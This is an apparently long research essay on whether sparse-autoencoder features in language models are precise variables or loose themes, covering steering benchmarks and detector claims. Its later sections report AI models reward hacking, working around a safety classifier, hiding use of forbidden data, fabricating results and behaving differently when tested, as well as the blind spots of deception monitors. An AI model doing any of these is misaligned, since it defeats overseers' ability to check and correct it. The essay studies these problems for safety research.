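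The 2020 paper showed a car feature that seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, hidden there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example. Cammarata also expects interpretation to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons around it, as in a crossword. Both points are reasons to expect few hidden combinations, but they don't guarantee it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*.

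### Is a job with offshoots a concept or a theme?

The single-neuron evidence strongly suggests that neurons don't respond to arbitrary mixtures. It is much less clear whether they represent concepts or themes, because "one main job" covers both, and an auditor could count all three of the following neurons as clean. The V-shape neuron responds to one property across cats, cars and pool tables, so it does not represent a theme. The *Titanic* neuron looks more like the Golden Gate Bridge unit, responding most strongly to one specific thing and more weakly to related material. The "diy" neuron responds to a chain of related things whose ends have little in common.

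The offshoots often appear only in weak activations, so a defender of the concept reading can say they hardly matter. Tigges and colleagues partly support this with their finding that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But 3% is still a lot of text, and references to the *Titanic* make up far less than that of a general language model's input. For a neuron like that one, most activations in the influential range would therefore have to be about something else. The concept reading holds only if almost all the influence comes from the very top of the range.

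Matched texts could help show whether the neuron represents the *Titanic* or a broader theme. A researcher could rewrite a passage about the *Titanic* to be about the *Lusitania*, another liner that sank, keeping the style and as many of the words as possible. If the neuron represents the *Titanic*, its activation should drop sharply. If it represents a theme, its activation should fall only a little, and should keep falling gradually as the subject changes to ferries and then to railways.

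To test the neuron's causal effect, researchers would also raise its activation in the *Lusitania* passage to the level it had in the original, and see whether the model's predictions moved towards "iceberg" and "1912" or only towards ships. For the "diy" neuron, they would check whether the same increase promotes the same words after "iy" as after "do it yourself". If it does, the neuron has one output for several inputs, like the John neuron, and its direction can have a single meaning even though it activates on texts with different meanings.

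## Evidence from steering

If a feature is a direction for editing activations, pushing them along it should change the model's output to match the feature, and steering can test this. But pushing activations towards a theme also changes the output, so steering helps decide between the two views only if they predict different changes.

### How a steering experiment works

A steering experiment needs a vector, a layer and a strength. Suppose a researcher wants a chat model to bring baseball into its answers. The vector could be the difference in means between texts about baseball and other texts, or the decoder vector of an SAE feature labelled "baseball". The researcher multiplies the vector by the strength and adds the result to the activation at the chosen layer. The strength affects how far the activation turns. If the activation has length 100 and the vector has length 1 and is perpendicular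 to it, a strength of 5 turns the activation by about 3 degrees and a strength of 50 turns it by about 27.

Researchers try a range of steering strengths because a push that is too weak changes nothing and one that is too strong produces gibberish. They score each output for the intended change and for fluency, usually with another language model as the judge. They should pick the best strength on one set of prompts and report the score on another, because otherwise luck will inflate the result.

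A good score shows that the later layers respond to the vector in a way that the judge recognises. But the model may never use that vector in ordinary operation. In Marks and Tegmark's control, a vector computed from likely and unlikely text changed a model's answers about truth. A good score also gives little information about what else the steering changed.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's responses began to focus on the bridge. Willison (2024) reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked it to name a pet pelican, it first suggested "Golden Gate" and remarked on the striking orange colour.

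As in the original clamping experiment, either a variable for the bridge or a theme centred on it would produce this result. Counting what else the answers mentioned would have been more informative. For instance, frequent mentions of Alcatraz, cable cars and the Eiffel Tower would suggest a theme.

### Changing one thing and leaving its neighbours alone

A better test changes one variable and checks that related ones stay the same. For example, a passage might describe someone driving out of San Francisco over the Bay Bridge, which is grey and leads to Oakland. A researcher turns up the Golden Gate feature and asks the model what colour the bridge is, where the driver will arrive, which city the driver left, and what the driver had for lunch. If the feature represents which bridge is present, the first two answers should change to orange and Marin County, and the other two should stay the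 same. If it represents a theme, the answers may mention fog and tourists but still say the driver will arrive in Oakland.

The steering strength should stay within the range that the feature reaches on real text, since ten times the maximum could hide fine distinctions. The edit should also work in several passages, and turning the feature down in a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge should have the opposite effect. As a control, the researcher could add an equally long vector for San Francisco landmarks in general. If the bridge feature does no better than this vector, there is little reason to call it a variable for the bridge.

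The score then needs to include both how often the intended answers changed and how often the others did. For example, two vectors might each produce the right bridge in 90% of cases, while one also changes 5% of the unrelated answers and the other changes 60%. A judge who checks only whether the bridge appears would give them the same score.

The hard part of a steering experiment is deciding in advance which of the model's answers should change. In Othello, the rules determine this. That makes Nanda and colleagues' board edits very good evidence, since an edit that disturbed other squares would have added errors. Language has no comparable rules, and most steering studies use looser criteria.

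### What AxBench measured

*AxBench* is the most widely cited comparison of steering methods. It covers two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the automatic labels of existing SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. Each method then had to detect the concept in new text and steer the model towards it.

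In the steering task, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. The team used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to test it. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0. For example, a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a question about tax would get 2, 0 and 2, for an overall score of 0.

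| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (cheap fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
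| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

For steering, prompting meant telling the model to include the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this is a strong baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Prompting's lead matters to anyone who needs a practical tool, but it has little bearing on whether features are directions or themes.

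The comparisons among vectors are more informative. Linear probes detected concepts about as well as differences in means but steered less than half as well, as one would expect if a direction that detects a concept well need not steer well when added to the activations. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single vector, and it scored more than three times as high as the SAE features. So the same layer often had a useful steering direction other than that of the SAE feature with the matching label.

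Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly. Better detection therefore did not fix the features' weakness at steering.

Girrbach and Akata cite the poor SAE scores in support of the thematic view, but if SAE features were themes with accurate labels, we would expect them to do fairly well on this task. The model has to bring up a subject while still answering the question, and the judge does not check whether related subjects came up too. A broad baseball theme could therefore get full marks for "home runs". This suggests that the low scores have another cause.

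### What excites a feature and what it does

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the benchmark used the wrong features. Automatic labels describe the texts that activate a feature, not necessarily its effect on the model's output.

To separate the two, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes most when they apply the model's final output step to it directly, a shortcut called the logit lens. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. They find the listed token that now ranks highest, calculate

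(1 − rank/vocabulary size) × probability,

and subtract the value for the model without the edit. For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the edit adds to it.

One feature in an early layer activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When the researchers amplified it, they saw no useful effect before the model began to repeat "school school school". A feature in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it promotes tokens that are forms of "hair". When this feature was amplified moderately, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength it wrote only "hair".

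When steered with the "primary" feature, the model behaved as if the previous word had been "primary", which is often followed by "school". We would expect this from a variable that represents the current word. The feature is certainly not a broad theme. Its label is misleading only if readers take it to describe the output, since steering did not make the model say "primary".

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and those in between scored low on both. The few features that scored high on both tended to promote words that accompany their top token, such as "lenses" for a feature whose top token was "contact".

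Filtering features by output score clearly improved steering. When only features scoring above 0.9 were used, the average number of listed tokens per generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while randomly chosen subsets of the same size did not raise it significantly. Counting these tokens is a partly circular test, because the output score uses the same list. On *AxBench*, where a judge instead compares the text with the concept, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

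Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over the benchmark's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. In their own runs, however, SAE features scored only 1.9 and 1.2 times as high with the filter as without it. The filter also removes the concept paired with each rejected feature, whereas the other methods' published scores cover all 500 concepts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping concepts that are hard to steer by any method.

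The output score also favours features that promote a single word. Suppose a theme feature makes each of a hundred cooking words half a percentage point more likely. Together, those words become 50 percentage points more likely, but the feature's output score is only about 0.005, which is below even a threshold of 0.01. The filter therefore selects features that are good for promoting particular words, but could discard some that are good for steering the model towards a subject.

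Jørgensen and Hansen got most of their improvement without the output score, which added only a modest gain. They matched features with the tags users had put on online forum posts, based on the share of each post's tokens that activated the feature. This method favours features that stay active throughout a discussion, as a feature for a theme would. The selected features outperformed random ones even with their old automatic labels, so the pipeline chose better features as well as better labels. Prompting also scored higher with the forum tags, probably because they are simpler concepts, and this must account for part of the gain.

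Steering with only one feature may be a mistake. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Features whose vectors resembled a probe's direction steered about as well as the top-ranked ones. This fits with feature splitting, since each split feature would carry only part of the effect.

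### Why some behaviours resist steering

Labels can't explain every steering failure, because vectors computed directly from labelled examples fail too. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that steering worked much better for some behaviours than for others, that reasonable changes to the prompt could make it fail, and that success depended more on the dataset than on the model.

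Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted online in February 2026), investigated why steering vectors are unreliable. It used 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chat model's attitudes and behaviour. One set tests short-sightedness with questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. For each question, Braun recorded the activation of Llama-2-7B-Chat after the short-sighted answer and after the alternative, and took the difference. The steering vector was the average of 250 such differences. Braun then added it to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured whether the gap between the two answers' logits moved in the intended direction.

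Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions. This share varied by behaviour, from 3% to 50% (no better than chance).

Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual activation differences used to compute it. The other is how far apart the two sets of activations lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Across the 36 behaviours, both had statistically significant correlations with the size of the effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

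In the most steerable datasets, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. The steering vector is shorter because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel when averaged. If all the differences have the same length, directional agreement is one divided by this ratio, so a ratio of 2 gives a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, and a ratio of 4 gives a cosine of 0.25, or about 76 degrees. Steering moved between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions the wrong way for the six most steerable behaviours, depending on how Braun worded the training prompts, and about half for the six least steerable.

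Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper from the same project, reaches the same conclusion. That conclusion is plausible, but low agreement can occur without a nonlinear representation.

Suppose each difference contains a behaviour part b, which is the same in every question, and an answer part t, which depends on whether the chosen answer was "A" or "B". If the behaviour corresponds to "A" in half the questions and to "B" in the rest, half the differences are b + t and half are b − t, so their average, the steering vector, is b. Suppose also that t has length 2 and is perpendicular to b. If b has length 1, each difference is 2.2 times as long as the steering vector. If b has length 0.5,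 the ratio is 4.1. The behaviour is a perfect direction in both cases, but it is weaker in the second, where Braun's measure would rank it among the least steerable behaviours.

The vector's length may also explain part of the correlation with effect size. Braun added the average difference without rescaling it, so behaviours with low agreement got a smaller push. A smaller push shouldn't usually reverse an effect, though, so the correlation with questions that moved the wrong way is stronger evidence that something about the direction is wrong.

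Braun also projected the activations onto directions learned by two linear classifiers. Even a dataset that was hard to steer then split into two groups with little or no overlap. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly and that only the steering failed, because the classifiers had been fitted to the same 1,000 activations. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier can separate so few points in that many dimensions under almost any labelling.

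Braun also made seven steering vectors for each behaviour by varying the training prompts, for instance by adding instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet all seven types worked about equally well on average. The types mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, but often on different questions within a behaviour. A vector that steers a behaviour is therefore not the only direction for it, since a nearly perpendicular one may work as well.

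The study covers one fairly old model and only two-choice answers. Its results are also correlational, as Braun says. A weak variable, a curved one and a loose theme could all produce low agreement.

### Steering with topics

Topic models built from SAE features provide a more direct test of whether themes are steerable. Zheng and colleagues ran documents through Gemma-2-9B and counted how often each feature of an SAE fired, ignoring the weakest 80% of its nonzero activations. After removing features that looked spurious or merely grammatical, they fitted ordinary topic models, including LDA, to these counts instead of to words. Each topic is a list of weights β over features. For example, one topic from a collection of US congressional bills had high weights on features for immigration status, government regulation and labour conditions.

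To turn a topic into a steering vector, they add up the decoder vectors dᵢ of its features in proportion to the weights and scale the result to length 1:

s = (β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …) / ‖β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …‖.

During generation they replace the activation's component along s with λs, so the topic's strength along s is λ regardless of what the text was about before. With the immigration topic and the prompt "A text about", the model wrote about a person who had permission to enter the United States. With a sports topic, the text was about local customs at λ = 10, the NBA draft at 30 and a college basketball player at 50.

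A judge model compared texts steered at several strengths with an equal number of unsteered texts and picked the one that best matched the topic. For the LDA version, it picked a steered text 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. Producing at least one good text across several strengths is easier than steering reliably at a single strength. About 80% of the steered texts it picked came from strengths of 30 or more.

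Zheng and colleagues say that steering preserved fluency. They measured perplexity, which is higher when the unsteered model assigns the text a lower probability. It rose from about 6.2 without steering to between 7.5 and 8.9 at a strength of 30, and to between 11 and 20 at the top strength of 50. The perplexity at the top strength is 1.8 to 3.2 times the baseline, which casts doubt on their claim. But well-written text about an unusual subject also has higher perplexity, so the measure may overstate the damage.

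They also checked how steering changed the probability the model gives to existing documents. Setting λ to 0, which removes the topic, made documents on that topic less likely compared with documents on another topic. High values of λ made them more likely. Vectors built from all of a topic's features had a larger effect than vectors built from its top one, five or ten.

These results contradict a strict division between thematic components and steerable directions, because here a theme is a direction that researchers can strengthen or remove. But the advantage of using all the features supports part of Girrbach and Akata's explanation for weak SAE steering, that each feature covers only part of a subject. The tests don't show fine control, because sports documents are easy to tell from immigration documents. A test of control over one variable would measure whether the vector for college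 basketball also affects text about professional basketball.

### Other reasons why steering fails

Steering can fail because the strength is wrong, even if the vector is fine. Trying many strengths usually reveals this, and both *AxBench* and Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each concept separately. In Braun's data, the lengths of the individual difference vectors clustered around their average for every behaviour, so a single strength should have suited most questions, and strength is unlikely to be the main problem there.

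Steering can also push activations outside their normal range, into values the later layers were not trained to handle. Typically, the text then becomes incoherent before the intended content appears, and a random vector of the same length does similar damage. On *AxBench*, stronger steering reduced instruction-following for every method. Moving activations towards a region's centroid should reduce this risk, although it also reduced fluency somewhat. This failure can affect features that represent variables as easily as those that represent themes.

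If the label is wrong, the edit has a clear and repeatable but unexpected effect, as with "primary" and "school". Describing the feature by what it does should then fix the problem. The judge can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts that matched or nearly matched the label, but the judge still gave them 0 on whether they included the concept.

For a curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays, the right displacement depends on the starting point. A fixed vector would therefore work from some starting points and miss or backfire from others, in a systematic pattern. Sorting the failures by starting activation would test this, and the questions that steering moved the wrong way in Braun's study are an obvious place to begin.

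A steering vector may also combine several features. SAE-Targeted Steering, a method Braun describes, learns which SAE features a steering vector activates, then builds a new vector that activates the intended feature and as few others as possible. If the new vector produces the intended change without the side effects, those effects came from other features mixed into the original vector, and a cleaner direction existed.

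The thematic explanation is that a feature has no single effect. Turning up a cooking theme might produce a recipe in one context, a restaurant review in another and a remark about knives in a third. A judge looking for recipes would call most of these failures. Scoring the same outputs against a narrow description and a broad one would test this explanation. If "recipes" scores badly and "food and cooking" scores well at the same strength and fluency, the feature is a theme and steering with it works.

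## Which interpretability claims each view supports

If a feature labelled "recipes" steers a model towards food in general, that would support the claim that the feature has something to do with food, but not the claim that an engineer can use it to switch recipes off.

### Five types of claim

Most claims based on a model's internals fall into five types. A label claim is that a unit means X. A detector claim is that we can tell when X occurs. An edit claim is that we changed X and nothing else. An absence claim is that X did not happen, because no unit for X was active. An inventory claim is that a list of units covers everything the model represents.

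| Claim | If units are directions the model uses | If units are themes | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The label fits weak activations as well as strong ones | The label fits the strongest activations, and a broader one fits the rest | Texts on one subject, with and without X |
| Detector | Few alarms on texts that only discuss X | Many alarms on texts that only discuss X | False-alarm and miss rates on realistic texts |
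| Edit | X changes and related things stay the same | The whole subject becomes more or less prominent | Checks on what should change and what should not, at ordinary strengths |
| Absence | Silence counts if the unit rarely misses X | Silence counts only for the kinds of X that the theme covers | Known cases of X, to see how often the unit stays silent |
| Inventory | A list of variables, without the ways they combine | A table of contents for the model's subject matter | Planted features that the list should contain, and a model that still works using only the listed units |

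Labels are the easiest claims to make and to overstate. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Matched texts, as suggested for the *Titanic* neuron, could distinguish these possibilities. If a hymn is rewritten to praise the sea, a unit for God should nearly stop firing, but a unit for a religious theme should not. A high score on an automatic labelling test can't show which label is right, since units from untrained networks can score well too.

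Evidence for one type of claim often doesn't support another. A detector reads a network's activations, while an edit usually shifts them, so a company with an excellent probe for deception would still have to test separately whether it can remove deception.

Inventory claims have the least evidence, although they need the most. In the test with planted features of unequal frequency, the best SAE design found 43% of the features. The list of features an SAE finds can also depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues note that if we stretch the activation space and the dictionary vectors together, the vectors still add up correctly, but the squared error that SAE training minimises changes. A different dictionary may then be the best one, even though the model behaves the same way. Even a complete list of variables would not support a guarantee about the model because, as Nanda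 points out, later layers respond to combinations.

### A hypothetical deception alarm

Suppose a developer monitors a chat model and 1 in 1,000 of its answers is deceptive. An SAE feature labelled "deception" fires on 90% of the deceptive answers. It also fires on 2% of the honest ones, because those discuss deception, for instance by explaining how phishing works or summarising a spy novel. In 100,000 answers, the feature fires on 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 4% of the answers it flags (90 of 2,088) are deceptive.

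Now suppose the feature tracks the act of deceiving rather than the topic. It still fires on 90% of the deceptive answers, but on only 1 in 10,000 honest ones.

| In 100,000 answers | Unit tracks the subject | Unit tracks the act |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest answers flagged | 1,998 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.3% | 90% |
| Deceptive share of unflagged answers | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 10,000 |

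The two units would score almost the same on a typical benchmark. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, the unit that tracks the subject would be 94% accurate and the one that tracks the act 95%. Even that small gap could disappear if none of the honest answers mentioned deception. To find out which kind of unit they have, developers should therefore test it on honest answers *about* deception. They should also estimate how common such answers are in real use.

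A unit that represents a direction can still be a poor alarm for deception. For half its alarms to be real, it can fire on at most 0.09% of honest answers, and interference from other features could easily push it above that rate. A unit that tracks a theme is useful for choosing which answers a person should read. Answers flagged by the unit that tracks the subject are 43 times as likely to be deceptive as an average answer, but that doesn't justify shutting the model down automatically.

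A second check can filter out many of the unit's false alarms. If a reviewer, human or machine, dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 4% to 46%.

### What silence shows

The last row of the table is nearly the same for both units. An absence claim depends mostly on how often the unit misses X, and much less on how often it fires for other reasons. If the unit fired on only half of the deceptive answers, about 1 in 2,000 of the answers it did not fire on would be deceptive, which is half the original risk of 1 in 1,000.

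A unit that tracks a broad theme can therefore give many false alarms and still support a claim of absence. If a unit fires on everything remotely connected with deception, its failure to fire is evidence that deception is absent. But the units researchers have examined often respond to a broad range of inputs and still miss some related ones, as the transit unit did with tunnel-boring machines. A model might also mislead a user without representing what it is doing as deception, in which case even a perfect deception unit would not fire.

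### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues sort the uses of SAEs by whether the researcher knows the concept beforehand. The tasks where SAEs have done badly, such as detecting basketball players, making a model less sycophantic, or removing its knowledge about biosecurity, all start with a known concept. In the tasks where SAEs have done well, the concept is an output that the researcher couldn't have named at the start. They argue that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are worse than other methods for acting on known ones.

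One of their examples is work by Movva and others on what makes people click on news headlines. The team trained an SAE on embeddings of texts, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain X get more engagement". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Similar work on the human ratings used to train chat models found that raters often preferred toxic answers.

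This position doesn't depend on what SAE features are. Suppose a feature labelled "protests" fires on only half of the headlines about protests, and also on some about strikes and riots. It is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the hypothesis that mentioning a protest affects clicks. To test this, a person or a language model can mark every headline that mentions a protest, and researchers can check whether those headlines get more clicks. As Peng and colleagues point out, the activations are no longer needed at that stage, so an unreliable feature does little harm, whether it is a badly fitted direction or a loose theme.

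The geometry matters more when the discovery is about a model than when it is about a collection of texts. Peng and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and others in which a model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". A "rabbit" feature was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues admit that a feature for animals in general would have made it hard to tell planning from improvising. Lindsey's team confirmed the plan by intervening on the model, so the evidence needed for edit claims is needed here too.

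Peng and colleagues discuss two objections to their view. One is that the most important problems may involve acting on known concepts, so a method that is good at discovery doesn't help much. The other is that their line between known and unknown concepts may be too sharp, since newer methods have improved steering with SAE features. They reply that many fields need discovery, and that they never meant to rule out success with known concepts.

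I think the best argument against the position, though, is that checking the SAE's hypotheses can show which ones are wrong but can't reveal those it missed.

A social scientist who misses a hypothesis loses an opportunity, but a safety auditor looking for unknown dangers may miss the one that matters. Dangerous behaviour is likely to be rare, and SAEs are most likely to miss rare behaviour. An auditor who finds a danger then has to detect or prevent it, which means acting on a known concept. Peng and colleagues could answer that the auditor can switch to an ordinary probe at that point, and that an SAE only has to beat other ways of searching. That answer is fair for research, but it doesn't justify telling anyone that the search found everything.

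### Claims in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic used SAE features for several of these claims in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how it tested the model. The features came from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and many of the analyses used early versions of the model.

The detector claim is about monitoring during training. Anthropic listed concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and found SAE features that matched them. It sampled training transcripts and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying remaining clusters.

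The removed clusters are the false alarms of the hypothetical example, so these features evidently respond to subjects as well as acts. The threshold alone would also produce many false alarms. If ordinary training transcripts resemble the comparison set, each feature flags about 1% of them, and if 1 in 1,000 contains the behaviour, at most about one flagged transcript in ten does. Anthropic gives no false-alarm or miss rate for the whole process. Its examples support the more modest claim that reviewers can use the features to find episodes worth reading. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for grading criteria, and the transcript includes the search commands.

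This use doesn't fit neatly into Peng and colleagues' division, because Anthropic chose most of the concepts in advance. But it fits their explanation for why discovery works, since people could check the results. Whether someone checks the results may matter more than whether the concept was already known.

The interpretation of other episodes depends on feature labels. In one, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired, and Anthropic describes the model as representing the restriction it ignored as a moral matter. That description is right if the feature tracks the model's judgement of its own act. If the feature is a theme, it may fire because working around a restriction resembles situations in which people in stories feel guilty. Running the same episode with a user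 who has approved the workaround would help distinguish these explanations, because a feature for wrongdoing should not fire in that case.

Anthropic is more careful about another episode, in which a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script and the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy and policy violations fired although the text mentioned neither, which counts against the idea that they respond only to words on those subjects. Anthropic concludes that the features track the model getting around a check, but does not conclude that the model thinks doing so is wrong. In the summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. Supporting that claim requires evidence that the model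 applies the concept of transgression to its own conduct, in addition to evidence that the concept is active.

The clearest claim based on inactive features concerns a model that was told not to read certain database records. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer to its task and used it without telling the user. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its breadth was accidental. Suppose accident and intent seemed equally likely beforehand, and such features fire on 90% of deliberate attempts and 2% of accidents. Their inactivity would then reduce the probability of intent to 9%. If they fire on only half of deliberate attempts, the probability is still 34%. Features for cheating did fire strongly once the answer appeared, so they can work in this setting. But nobody reports how often they fire when a model plans such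 a search, and we need that rate to judge the claim.

The edit result is the most informative about geometry. In one session, the model searched the computer's memory for login credentials. Turning up a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour, often because the model refused to continue. Turning the feature down also reduced it, because the idea did not arise and the model did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common, while larger increases mostly led to refusals.

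If the feature simply controlled risky behaviour, turning it up should have made the hunting more common. If it simply tracked perceived danger, turning it down should have made the model less cautious. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the act and a negative association with it, which is closer to a theme than to a single variable. The experiment supports the claim that the feature affects the behaviour, but an engineer could not have predicted the direction of the effect from the label.

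By September, Anthropic was using a different tool for this kind of investigation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. A Claude-based investigator used it to look for anything in the activations that differed from what the model wrote. This method doesn't use an SAE dictionary, so it is an alternative to SAEs for discovery, the task Peng and colleagues recommend them for.

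Written explanations raise the same question as labels. In one session, the model claimed that a new strategy for a game had won "in my runs", and the tool's explanations described the model as inventing the experiment. The model had no way to run code, so we already know the result was made up. The explanations matter only for the further claim that the model knew this too. To test that claim, researchers could put the same sentence in a session where the model really had run the game. If the explanations still mentioned invention, they would be describing a style of writing. Other monitoring had flagged the transcripts, and all the activations came from an early snapshot, so the findings don't show how often the released model invents results.

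### Steering against evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models express suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to detect the model's awareness of being tested even when the model didn't mention it. One detector was the difference in mean activations between prompts that described the situation as a test and prompts that didn't, and another was an activation verbalizer, an earlier tool for describing activations in words. The two agreed only weakly, so either at least one was often wrong or they were measuring different things. The first detector was built from prompts that explicitly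 mentioned a test, so it may not detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

The verbalizer had a better control, ordinary internal coding sessions, where it found signs of awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. Across the filtered audit conversations, 7.6% of the model's turns showed such signs, spoken or unspoken. But the audits involved high-stakes subjects and the coding sessions mostly didn't, and Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in real high-stakes use. A fair comparison would need real conversations on the same subjects.

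Anthropic also steered an earlier version of the model away from evaluation awareness by subtracting vectors for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. It compared the results with those of control vectors built from unrelated sentences, such as ones about a train arriving or leaving. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, mainly by cooperating with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

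Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses this result in its case that the model's overall risk is very low. Its main evidence is monitored use of the model for real work inside the company. Steering covers more extreme situations that such use doesn't include. The argument from steering combines an edit claim (steering made the model treat tests as real) with an absence claim (serious hidden misbehaviour would then have appeared).

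The experiment only partly supports the edit claim. The control vectors had weaker effects, which suggests that the content of the awareness vectors mattered. But if those vectors represent the theme of tests and monitoring, subtracting them could make the model talk less about tests even though it still distinguishes them from real use. It could also make the model less wary in general, which would explain the extra cooperation with misuse. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could steer a model known to behave differently when told it is being tested, and check whether the difference disappears.

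The absence claim has less support, and Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect such misbehaviour. Researchers could get such evidence by training a model to misbehave only when it believes a situation is real, then checking whether steering exposes the misbehaviour. Anthropic has run four similar exercises to test its whole auditing process, using models it had deliberately made misaligned. The audits caught the misaligned models in the first three. In the latest, the model inserted bugs into code only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions. The audit missed this behaviour, but Anthropic's separate monitoring detected it.
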